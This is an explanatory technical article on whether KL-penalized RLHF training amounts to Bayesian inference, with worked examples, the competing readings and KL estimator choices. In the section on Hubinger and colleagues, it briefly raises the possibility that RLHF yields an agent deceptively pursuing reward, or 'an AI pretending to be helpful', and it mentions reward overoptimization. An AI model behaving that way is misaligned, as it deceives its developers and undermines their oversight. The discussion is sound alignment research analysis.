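# Objections to interpreting reward as a likelihood in RLHF

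## Training with a KL penalty and its match with Bayes' rule

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using human judgments of its answers. Developers use those judgments to fit a second model that gives each answer a numerical score, called the reward, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to an earlier version of itself. The best possible result of this training has the same algebraic form as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. The earlier model takes the place of the prior probability, and the exponential of the reward takes the place of the likelihood.

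Researchers disagree about how much this match explains. Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that the training approximates a Bayesian posterior and that this explains its success. Others treat the penalty as regularization, a practical restraint on optimization justified by its effects, and see little more than a shared formula in its resemblance to Bayes' rule.

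### From base model to reward model

For a given prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over possible responses. A base model has learned only to predict text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned one base model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT. Human labelers wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), to adjust the fine-tuned model to raise its reward on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

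The penalty in that last step measures distance from a fixed reference model, π0, which is often not the base model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual choice as the model already fine-tuned on good answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), whose recipe later work followed, started from GPT-2. For the experiments on writing style, Ziegler and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a corpus of books and then lowered its sampling temperature, which shifts probability towards text that was already likely. So the "prior" in the Bayesian reading is whichever model the developers picked, including any adjustments they had already made to it.

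The reward model takes a prompt and a response y and returns a number, r(y). Developers usually fit it to comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests. To get from comparisons to scores, one needs an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, on which response y beats response y' with probability

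σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

A lead of one point means that people pick the better response about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The developers then choose the reward function under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. (Ziegler and colleagues offered four responses at a time and made the probability of each choice proportional to exp(r), which reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are only two.)

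Fitting the reward model involves a likelihood in the ordinary statistical sense, where the data are human choices and the hypotheses are candidate reward functions. The Bayesian reading uses a different likelihood, whose hypotheses are the responses. Only differences between rewards enter the Bradley–Terry formula, so adding any constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the fit. This makes it awkward to interpret exp(r) as a probability. The formula does fix the scale of the rewards, but Ziegler and colleagues gave that up too when they rescaled the reward to have mean 0 and variance 1 on samples from the reference model.

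### The objective and its optimum

Fix one prompt and let π(y) be the probability that the model in training gives response y. The training tries to maximize

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π0).

The term E[r(y)] is the average reward of responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π, π0), is the average of log(π(y)/π0(y)) over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β sets how much the average reward must increase to justify a given departure from π0. This formulation is still standard. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) gives it as the objective behind KL-regularized training with PPO and with GRPO, a variant of PPO common in the training of reasoning models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites recent work that drops the penalty as too conservative for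 long chains of reasoning. Without the penalty, π0 disappears from the objective and the match with Bayes' rule no longer holds.

With β above zero, one distribution maximizes J:

π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman calls π* the tilted distribution, because it is π0 tilted towards high reward. The check is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. Substituting that for r(y) in the objective makes the π0 terms cancel and leaves

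J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*. The argument requires Z to be finite, which holds if the reward has an upper bound, and π0 to give every response nonzero probability.

The identity is more useful than the formula for π* alone because it holds for every π, not only at the optimum. A real network may be unable to represent π* exactly, but Dymetman points out that, among the distributions it can represent, the one with the highest J also has the smallest KL(π, π*). *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) therefore recommends using the objective to measure how close a trained model is to the optimum, up to a constant. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, give the same proof and note that it also underlies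 variational inference, the standard technique for approximating a posterior that is too hard to compute with the nearest member of a simpler family.

A small example makes the formula concrete. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model π0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Reward r | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Optimum π* at β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
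| Optimum π* at β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 |

For β = 1, the products π0(y) exp(r(y)) are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing them by their sum, Z = 2.15, gives the third row. Response C has the highest reward but does not become the most probable, because the reference model gave it such a low probability. A model that always answered C would get a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for an objective of −0.30. The untrained reference model scores 0.50 and the optimum scores 0.77. Halving β halves the penalty, so always answering C scores 0.85. That is above the reference model's 0.50 but below the new optimum of 1.06. As β falls towards zero, the optimum's probability on C approaches 1, and as β grows, the optimum approaches π0.

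### Bayes' rule beside the optimum

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after some evidence e has come in:

p(h | e) = p(h) p(e | h) / p(e).

Set beside the formula for π*, the terms line up one by one.

| Bayes' rule | KL-regularized training |
|---|---|
| hypothesis h | response y |
| prior p(h) | reference model π0(y) |
| likelihood p(e given h) | exp(r(y)/β) |
| probability of the evidence p(e) | normalizing sum Z |
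| posterior p(h given e) | optimum π*(y) |

The example with β = 1 matches a Bayesian update by someone who starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for A, B and C. They then see evidence that is e ≈ 2.7 times as likely if B is true as if A is, and e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely if C is, so their probabilities should become 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would move them to 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the row for β = 0.5, so halving β is equivalent to counting the evidence twice.

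Authors differ in how literally they take this table. Hwang and colleagues call the reference model the prior and the exponentiated reward the likelihood without reservation. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, more cautiously describes a "generalized Bayes update" with a "pseudo-likelihood". The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the reference distribution both a Bayesian and an optimization reading, calling it "a language prior and a trust region" (a zone that the optimizer should not leave). *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) presents the same optimum as an energy-based model in which the reward is negative energy. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know this distribution as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, Kappen and Todorov derived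 related results in control theory in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered them.

Every reading gives the same numbers for A, B and C, so the form of the equation cannot show which reading is right. The same form describes a heated gas and a change in belief equally well.

### The optimality variable

The likelihood entry in the table needs more explanation than the others. A likelihood is the probability of something that someone observed, but in the example exp(r/β) takes the values 1, 2.7 and 7.4, which are not probabilities. Their scale doesn't matter, because multiplying all the likelihoods by the same constant leaves the posterior unchanged. It is harder to say what observation they are supposed to be likelihoods of.

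Levine (2018) gives the usual answer in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. He adds a binary optimality variable O, where O = 1 means that an action is optimal, and sets the probability of O = 1 given the action to exp(r). Conditioning on O = 1 gives a posterior in which probability rises exponentially with reward. Korbak and colleagues apply this construction to language models, with π0 as the prior over texts.

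This is a valid probability only if the reward never exceeds zero, which we can ensure by subtracting the maximum reward from every reward. In the example, the rewards become −2, −1 and 0. At β = 1, the probability of O = 1 is 0.14 for A, 0.37 for B and 1 for C. The average probability under π0 is 0.29, and Bayes' rule gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, as before.

The definition of O guarantees this result, and the same definition would turn a reward for using few commas into a likelihood. Nobody observes O or estimates how often it occurs. Levine grants that the definition may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice" and defends it by the posterior it leads to. He also shows that deleting O and multiplying the prior directly by exp(r) gives identical results, so keeping the variable is "simply a notational convenience". *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*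 (2025) likewise introduces the link between optimality and exponentiated reward with "we assume".

The match with Bayes' rule can mean more if the reward is already defined in terms of a probability. Korbak and colleagues give an example in which r(y) is the logarithm of the probability that a text y is inoffensive. O = 1 is then the event that the text is inoffensive, and with β = 1 the optimum is the reference model conditioned on that event. A reward model fitted to comparisons does not define such an event.

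In Levine's derivation, the match is exact when the model's own choices determine the outcome, as they do when it writes out an answer. But an agent that uses tools also receives unpredictable responses from its environment, and conditioning on O = 1 changes the probabilities of those responses too, as if the agent could control them. Levine warns that the resulting policy can take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward. He avoids this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed, which makes the inference approximate. Hwang and colleagues, who work with agents in simulated shops and laboratories, instead count the environment's responses as part of the policy, so their equality applies to the agent and environment together, not to the agent alone.

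*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) raises a different objection. It finds "a clear and simple shortcoming" in Levine's framing and proposes a modified method meant to handle statistical inference properly. Reinforcement learning generally involves learning about an unknown system from data, but O encodes what the designer wants and is not data about any system.

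### What an interpretation can add

The reward, β and π0 determine the optimum, so someone who sees the penalty as a restraint and someone who sees π0 as a prior will both calculate 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. An experiment in which training reached those values would show that the optimizer works, but it wouldn't be evidence for either reading, because both accept the same objective and the values follow from it by algebra. Support for the Bayesian reading has to come from questions that the algebra doesn't settle.

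One question is which reward and which β to use. If r/β is the log-probability of some observation, specifying that observation should also determine β. If the KL penalty is instead read as regularization, β is a setting to tune until people like the results. Ziegler and colleagues treated it this way. Because runs with the same β ended at quite different distances from the reference model, in some experiments they adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. A Bayesian would need to explain why the strength of the evidence should depend on how far the model has already moved.

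The formula also doesn't determine how a network trained on some prompts will behave on others, because it gives an optimum for each prompt separately. A defender of the Bayesian reading might predict that the trained model will keep the reference model's odds between equally good responses on unfamiliar prompts too. The formula guarantees this only where training has reached the optimum. Elsewhere, the prediction is a claim about the network that an experiment could refute.

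The two readings also differ on what counts as a mistake. Fan notes that practical algorithms optimize substitutes for J and need not reach π*. Suppose that training with β = 1 stops at probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for A, B and C. The objective is then 0.60, which is better than the reference model's 0.50 but short of the possible 0.77. Under the Bayesian reading, the model has become overconfident, because it gives C a probability of 60% when the prior and the evidence support 34%. Under the regularization reading, the objective is below its maximum, but if people prefer the new answers, the developer may reasonably conclude that β was too high and keep the model. The Bayesian verdict is stronger, and it holds only if 34% was the right degree of belief in something. That requires π0 to have been a belief and the reward to have provided evidence about it.

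## The case that this training is Bayesian inference

The case for the Bayesian reading starts with a failure that occurs when developers train a language model on reward alone. Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty fixes this failure by turning reward maximization into Bayesian inference.

### Collapse under pure reward maximization

Without the penalty, a model maximizes the average reward by giving all the probability to the response with the highest reward. In the example with A, B and C, the optimal model always answers C, however improbable C was at the start. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They cite reports of it from translation, summarization, story generation, dialogue and code generation, where models' output became less fluent and less varied.

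Better exploration would not help, because an optimizer that tried every possible response would still settle on C. Korbak and colleagues argue that a better reward would not help either, because even if C truly is the best response, we wouldn't want a model that produces nothing else. Critics reject this second claim, since a reward could be designed to favor variety directly. Korbak and colleagues grant that someone who wants a translation or a summary may care only about the single best one. But they answer that a full distribution lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. Methods that draw on the whole distribution can do better.

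Maximizing reward forces collapse onto a single response only if that response earns more reward than every other. Suppose the reward is a yes-or-no check that A fails and B and C pass. Every split between B and C then earns the maximum reward, including 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, which is the reference model with A filtered out. This filtered model earns the same reward as always answering C, but even a tiny KL penalty favors the filtered model because it is closer to the reference model than any other distribution that earns full reward.

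### What the posterior is supposed to explain

Korbak and colleagues claim first that the Bayesian view explains where the penalty comes from. Developers can fold the penalty into the reward by defining an adjusted reward,

r'(y) = r(y) + β log(π0(y)/π(y)),

and maximizing its average. This looks like ordinary reinforcement learning again, except that the reward now depends on the model in training. Raising the probability of a response lowers its adjusted reward. For A, B and C with β = 1, the adjusted rewards start at 0, 1 and 2, and at the optimum all three equal 0.77, so no further shift of probability would help. Korbak and colleagues object that the adjusted reward only redescribes the objective. It doesn't explain why anyone should add this term and not some other.

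Their explanation begins with the optimality variable O, with β = 1 and the rewards shifted as before so that exp(r(y)) is a valid probability. For any model π, the overall probability of O = 1 under the reference model satisfies

log p(O = 1) = log Σ π(y) · [exp(r(y)) π0(y)/π(y)] ≥ E[r(y)] − KL(π, π0).

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the training objective, including the penalty. In the example, with rewards of −2, −1 and 0, the left-hand side is −1.23. The right-hand side is −1.50 for the reference model and reaches −1.23 only at the optimum. Statisticians call the right-hand side an evidence lower bound, and maximizing it is the standard form of variational inference.

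So the penalty follows from the inference problem and doesn't have to be added as a safeguard. But the derivation assumes that π0 is the prior and that exp(r) is the probability of O = 1. It also doesn't determine how large β should be, because Korbak and colleagues absorb β into the reward. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), describes β as a hyperparameter "without a clear meaning".

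The derivation comes from control as inference, a framework that Levine reviewed in 2018. It puts an agent's actions, preferences and surroundings into one probabilistic model and finds good actions by inference. Levine argues for it mainly on practical grounds, because it lets researchers apply approximate inference methods to control problems and extend the model, for instance to agents that observe only part of their situation. His version corresponds to maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its behavior varied. Korbak explains that if π0 gave every text the same probability, the KL penalty would reduce to the usual bonus for variety, so RLHF amounts to the same scheme with an informed prior. He adds that π* stays fixed throughout training, while most maximum entropy algorithms revise their target as they learn, which makes fine-tuning closer to textbook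 inference in that respect.

Second, Korbak and colleagues prefer to treat a language model as a generative model, whose whole range of outputs matters. Reinforcement learning treats it as a policy, a rule for choosing the best action. At the optimum, equally rewarded responses keep the same relative odds they had in the reference model. On this account, that is why penalized training can preserve fluency and variety. A defender of the regularization reading can say much the same, since a model that stays close to a fluent and varied one will tend to be fluent and varied.

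The third point, and the one Korbak and colleagues value most, is that the Bayesian reading separates modeling from inference. Developers first define a target distribution and then look for a way to sample from it. The target need not involve an exponentiated reward. For a dialogue system that must never curse, they can give every response containing a curse a probability of zero and rescale the probabilities of the rest. They can then fine-tune a model towards that target, or leave the model unchanged and discard any response that contains a curse. If the results are bad, either the target failed to capture what people want or the approximation missed the target. Any optimization problem allows a similar division between objective and optimizer. The Bayesian reading adds a reason to treat the objective as a distribution, which developers can sample from using methods other than reinforcement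 learning.

Korbak's thesis adds two arguments. The first is a reply to people who think a model with the right reward should leave human text behind because that text is full of bias and error. Korbak argues that we will never be certain of having the right reward, and that staying close to human text may keep a model's behavior understandable. This is a good reason for a penalty, but it treats the reference model as a regularizer that limits the damage a faulty reward can do. His second argument is more distinctively Bayesian. The posterior from one update can serve as the prior for the next, so supervised fine-tuning and RLHF become successive updates on evidence about human preferences. That would make sense of the common choice of an already fine-tuned model as π0.

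### The double dissociation

Korbak and colleagues also conclude that RLHF owes its success to divergence minimization and that reward maximization is incidental. They reason that maximizing reward leads to degeneration unless divergence is also minimized, and that divergence minimization works well even without reinforcement learning. They call this a double dissociation, a neuropsychologists' term for cases where either of two abilities can fail while the other stays intact.

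The second half of the argument depends on Generative Distributional Control (GDC), a method from *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) by Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman. GDC starts from an explicit target p, written as unnormalized weights P(y), and trains the model to minimize KL(p, π). RLHF minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(π, p). The order matters because the divergence is an average over responses drawn from the first distribution. As a result, RLHF mainly penalizes the model for producing responses that are unlikely under the target, while GDC mainly penalizes it for assigning too little probability to the target's likely responses.

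In practice, GDC can draw responses from the model and raise the probability of each in proportion to P(y)/π(y). That ratio resembles a reward, but the training can't be maximizing its average, because the average never changes:

E[P(y)/π(y)] = Σ π(y) · P(y)/π(y) = Σ P(y) = Z.

If the target is the optimum at β = 1, the ratios for A, B and C under the reference model are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, with an average of 2.15. Under the finished model all three ratios are 2.15, so the average is unchanged. Training has moved the model to the target without raising its average "reward".

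GDC therefore minimizes a divergence without maximizing a reward, and Korbak and colleagues describe its results as comparable with those of KL-regularized training. The two approaches still overlap in technique. Korbak reports in his thesis that GDC's updates suffer from the same noise as ordinary reinforcement learning, and that a standard reinforcement learning remedy, subtracting a constant baseline (here Z), made training more stable on small batches and helped models meet their constraints better.

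The first half of the argument is less secure. It describes the end result of reward maximization, and developers can stop training before reaching it. Dymetman cites recent work on reasoning models that omits the penalty. Where collapse does occur, it doesn't support the Bayesian reading over the regularization reading. Removing the penalty removes both the target distribution and the restraint on optimization, so we should expect problems on either reading.

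Even if both halves hold, the argument supports distribution matching, a broader idea than Bayesian inference. Korbak and colleagues themselves count ordinary supervised training as divergence minimization, with the training data as the target. In that description, the model has a distribution to match but no prior to update by Bayes' rule.

With GDC, developers can require that half of a model's texts mention women. No reward for a single text expresses this, because the requirement concerns the whole collection. If 20% of the reference model's texts mention women, the closest distribution that meets the requirement multiplies the odds of such texts by 4. If the share is 40%, the factor is 1.5. The target has the same form as π*, with a weight on each text, but the weight depends on how often the reference model already mentions women. A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation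 favors one hypothesis over another, and it doesn't depend on their prior probabilities. Korbak still calls such targets conditioned models in his thesis. That is fair if conditioning means making the smallest change that satisfies a constraint, but this kind of conditioning doesn't apply Bayes' rule to an observation.

*Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates* (2026) distinguishes the many "posterior-like" updates in this field from those that are literally Bayesian. To be Bayesian in this stricter sense, an update needs a single joint distribution over responses and evidence, and the optimum must equal the conditional distribution that it implies. The reward must then equal the logarithm of the ratio of posterior to prior, up to a constant. Rewards for different pieces of evidence must also be consistent with each other, since conditioning on two pieces of evidence must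 give the same result in either order. The example reward, the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, can meet these conditions, but nothing in RLHF ensures that a reward fitted to human comparisons does.

### Which condition did training impose?

For Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), whether RLHF is Bayesian inference is more than a question of terminology. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, they suggest that we can understand a pretrained language model as a predictor of the world as seen through a "camera", meaning the whole process that collected its training text. A prompt conditions the predictor on certain words having appeared. RLHF could condition it on something less direct, such as the next text satisfying some criterion.

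If RLHF conditions the pretrained model, developers can ask which condition a reward imposes and choose one they consider safe. If training instead produces an agent that pursues high reward, perhaps deceptively, changing the condition would give no assurance of safety, because the agent would keep pursuing its objective. Hubinger and colleagues call the first possibility the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and judge it "plausible, but uncertain". They describe two ways it could be wrong. First, a model that predicts people must represent how people pursue goals, and training could repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs. Second, a complex condition might take more to encode than a simple agent that works out for itself what earns reward.

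If Korbak and colleagues' theorem held in practice, it would support the hypothesis but would not identify what the model is being conditioned on. A reward for helpfulness is compatible with two descriptions of who is writing the text, "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". These could lead to the same responses on every training prompt but different responses on a new one. In *Interactions with other approaches*, the part of their work that covers fine-tuning, Hubinger and colleagues suggest narrowing the options by asking people how probable it is that an output has some yes-or-no property and using the logarithm of their answer as the reward. Failing that, they recommend a bounded reward, which limits how far the update can go.

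Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that the penalty matters much, because an explicit KL penalty often achieves little more than stopping training at a chosen KL distance. They cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which the penalty increased the learned reward at a given distance but not the true reward that the learned one stood in for. They don't believe that the theorem covers early stopping, but they expect the practical difference to be small. They add that their hypothesis concerns how a model generalizes, which reward measurements don't settle. Still, if early stopping works about as well, convergence to a posterior can't be what makes the training succeed. Hubinger and colleagues also note that trained models often lose variety that they should have kept at the theoretical limit.

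Korbak and colleagues concede two gaps in their Bayesian account. It doesn't yet explain why average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, as Bai and colleagues found. It also offers little guidance on choosing hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training. If the second gap extends to β, it is the more serious one for a theory of evidence, because β determines how much trust to place in the observation. With no penalty, the observation counts as "absolute truth", as Hubinger and colleagues put it, but a Bayesian who had specified the observation would already know how far to trust it.

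## The case that the KL penalty is a regularizer

The developers who introduced the KL penalty to language model training gave mostly practical reasons for it. They wanted to raise a reward without losing what the model had already learned, and penalizing distance from the earlier model was a simple way to do that. On the regularization reading, these reasons fully explain the penalty.

### Why developers added the penalty

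Jaques, Gu and colleagues were early to fine-tune a sequence model this way, in *Sequence Tutor* (2017). They trained a network on existing melodies, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory, with a KL penalty to preserve what it had learned from the data. Alongside this practical aim, they used probabilistic vocabulary, calling the network trained on melodies a "prior policy" and deriving their methods from KL control, a branch of control theory.

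Ziegler and colleagues gave several purposes for the penalty when they applied it to GPT-2. It encourages varied output, and it keeps the model within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the experiments on writing style, it also helped define the task, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the first two purposes in *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020).

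These purposes favor different readings. If the penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes on unfamiliar text, a reward that was exact everywhere would remove that reason for it, whereas Bayes' rule needs the prior however exact the likelihood is. But when the reference model supplies coherence that the reward doesn't measure, it adds information about what good text is, which is much closer to what a prior does.

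Recent papers mostly describe the penalty as a safeguard. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) say in *A Comedy of Estimators* that it limits drift in the model's language, overoptimization of the reward and the forgetting of earlier skills. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that it stabilizes training and prevents overfitting. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert describes other regularization methods that leading developers have used to stabilize optimization in their own setups, and doesn't expect them to work everywhere. One example comes from InstructGPT. Fine-tuning had made the model worse at some public language benchmarks, so Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training. They also tried a much larger KL coefficient, but it lowered the reward and didn't fully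 restore performance on the benchmarks.

None of this settles what the penalty does, since a term can work for reasons its inventors didn't have in mind. For example, statisticians introduced ridge regression to stabilize estimates by penalizing large coefficients, but the same calculation gives the most probable coefficients under a Gaussian prior centered on zero. This Bayesian account is informative because it determines how large the penalty should be. The right size is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, both of which a statistician can try to estimate. A Bayesian account of the KL penalty would be equally informative if it determined what β should be.

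### Should a model spread its answers?

When Korbak presented the Bayesian reading online, other researchers disputed its premise that a model should keep its probability spread over many responses. One objection was that a model should give the answer that looks best in light of everything it believes, rather than choose at random. In the example with A, B and C, the optimum at β = 1 still gives A, the worst response, 28% of the time, which doesn't benefit the user if the rewards measure what the user wants. Its average reward is 1.06, while always answering C would earn 2.

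Random answers help someone who samples a model many times and keeps the best attempt, because a model with no memory of its earlier attempts would otherwise repeat itself. The critics replied that developers could instead reward the model for solving the problem given that its previous tries had failed. An answer too similar to a failed one would then score badly, so training would not settle on a single response. They argued that anyone who wants diversity should put it in the reward, and that staying close to web text is a hack by comparison, since there is no particular reason to expect its variety to be the kind that makes ten attempts more useful than one.

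One critic also distinguished two meanings of "distribution collapse". Collapse onto repetitive nonsense is bad and tends to stall learning. Collapse onto the best possible response is bad only if variety has value in itself, which Korbak and colleagues had mostly assumed rather than argued. We want a spread of probabilities in a weather forecast, but not when we need only the shortest path through a maze.

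Korbak replied, as he does in his thesis, that nobody has a perfect reward model. Human text may already come close to what people want, in which case fine-tuning only has to change the distribution a little, and the reward model only has to be accurate on text resembling human text. Another participant added that staying near existing data is an important protection if people never learn to give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether a complicated answer is true. This participant also argued that, even with reliable feedback, someone who wants a predictor of the world has a principled reason to stay close to the data, because the feedback then selects a conditional distribution from that predictor. This is the RLHF conditioning hypothesis of Hubinger and colleagues, stated as a goal for training.

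The critics didn't want to abolish the KL penalty. One of them valued it because it keeps the language model exploring and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up. On this view, the reason to stay close to the starting model lasts only until developers have collected new judgments and refitted the reward model, whereas a prior keeps its influence until the evidence outweighs it.

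Korbak came to see the dispute as mostly philosophical, about whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of a distribution over texts. He allowed that for a decision-maker, closeness to the original distribution might have only instrumental value. This is a large concession because a coding agent is a decision-maker on any ordinary description, and for such systems it leaves the penalty as a means to an end, as in the regularization reading. One critic conceded in return that developers may have started using the penalty as an optimization hack and then discovered through it that they had wanted the posterior all along. He thought this was an empirical question. Answering it would require a reward good enough that people could compare its top-scoring outputs with samples from π* without reward model errors confusing the result.

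### Limiting the steps instead

A more technical objection was that the KL penalty is replaceable. PPO already limits how far the model can move in each update, so a developer who tunes PPO well can remove the KL term and rely on that limit instead. According to this objection, when training changes a model only a little, any sensible method that raises the reward while controlling the change should work. Korbak answered that step-size limits and early stopping are themselves implicit KL penalties, and that we can still see them as updating a prior.

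An idealized calculation supports him up to a point. Suppose that each update maximizes the average reward minus η times the KL divergence from the model as it stood before that update. Each step then multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/η) and rescales them. After n steps, starting from π0, the model is

πn(y) ∝ π0(y) exp(n r(y)/η).

This is the tilted distribution with β = η/n. With η = 10, the probabilities of A, B and C after ten steps are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, the optimum for β = 1. After twenty steps they are 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66, the optimum for β = 0.5. PPO's limit is cruder, and a real network changes its answers to many prompts at once, so the equality is only a rough guide. Still, it shows why stopping early and penalizing distance could produce similar policies.

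The calculation is also awkward for the Bayesian reading because the number of times the reward counts as evidence doubles between step ten and step twenty, although the developer has observed nothing new. If every stopping point is a posterior, the strength of the evidence depends on how long training runs.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested the comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Since human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They fitted smaller reward models to its choices, trained language models against those, and recorded both the learned reward and the "true" one as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the learned reward but not the "true" one, so it acted much like early stopping. Hubinger and colleagues cite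 this result. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other reinforcement learning experiments, but warned that the result might be sensitive to their training settings.

The experiment measured reward against distance, and two models can match on both while giving quite different answers. The result therefore weakens the case for the penalty, but it doesn't show that penalized and early-stopped models produce the same distribution of answers.

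Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *ARMOR* for mathematical reasoning, using a different kind of reward based on whether the final answer was correct. They first trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, without a KL penalty. Accuracy on separate competition problems rose and then fell while the training reward kept climbing. They then resumed training from the point of peak accuracy, using the model at that point as the reference, with various values of β. At 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At 1, it prevented the decline, but the model also stopped improving.

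Correctness is judged the same way in training and testing, so errors in a learned reward can't explain this decline. Huang and colleagues blame the penalty's direction. Like any reverse KL divergence, it increases only slightly when the model stops producing good responses that the reference model would have written, so the model can narrow onto a few shortcuts. Their remedy is to put a correct answer from the reference model into every batch of attempts. These findings weaken the case for the KL penalty as a regularizer, because if only its effects justify it, poor effects are a good reason to use something else.

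The KL penalty is useful in some conditions. Shah and colleagues trained models asynchronously, a common way to speed up large runs, in which the model learns from responses that older versions of itself generated. Training was unstable without a penalty but stable with β = 0.005 and a suitable implementation, even when the responses came from a version many updates old. We can describe the penalty's role here as stabilizing training, without interpreting the trained model as a posterior.

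### When the code follows another gradient

Both readings usually take for granted that training at least aims at π*. Whether it does depends on how the code computes the penalty. The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response, which is far too many to list, so developers estimate it from responses that the model has just written. Shah and colleagues studied two common estimators. For a sampled response y, let ρ = π0(y)/π(y). Then

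K1 = −log ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

The average of ρ over the model's own responses is 1, so both estimators have the right average, KL(π, π0). Their values for A, B and C at the optimum for β = 1 are as follows.

| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the trained model | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | |
| K1 | −0.77 | 0.23 | 1.23 | 0.30 |
| K3 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.30 |

K3 is never negative and varies less from one response to the next, so developers often prefer it. In practice, they compute either estimator for each token (a word or part of a word) and add up the results.

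An estimator of the KL penalty can have the right average and still push the model in the wrong direction. Training changes the average penalty by changing both the estimate for each response and how often the model writes that response. The true gradient includes both effects. If developers subtract the penalty from the reward, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, the update includes only the change in how often the model writes each response. If they add the penalty to the loss, which the software differentiates directly, the update includes only the change in the estimates, because the software can't differentiate through sampling.

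With K1, the change in the estimates averages to zero, so K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient. When K1 is in the loss instead, it adds noise but on average doesn't pull the model towards the reference model, whatever β the developer has chosen.

K3 in the loss, the arrangement that GRPO made popular, does pull the model back, but along a different path. Shah and colleagues show that it follows the forward divergence, KL(π0, π), separately for each token. If A, B and C are single tokens, we can work out where such training settles:

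π(y) = β π0(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 1 this gives 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48, when π* is 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The reward no longer acts like a likelihood either. Training here multiplies the odds of C against A by about 10.6. Starting from a reference model that gave all three responses equal probability, the factor would be about 4.9. Under Bayes' rule it would be e² ≈ 7.4 in both cases.

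Putting K3 in the reward is worse. In the same single-token case, its gradient is that of the intended penalty minus the forward divergence, so it trains the model to abandon responses that the reference model favors. The objective grows without limit as the probability of those responses approaches zero, so it has no maximum.

Shah and colleagues tried all four arrangements on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training them on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value of β, and K1 in the loss was unstable at several. The other two arrangements trained stably, and K1 in the reward, the only one of the four with the correct gradient, performed better. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage over K3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16%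 and 4% for Llama.

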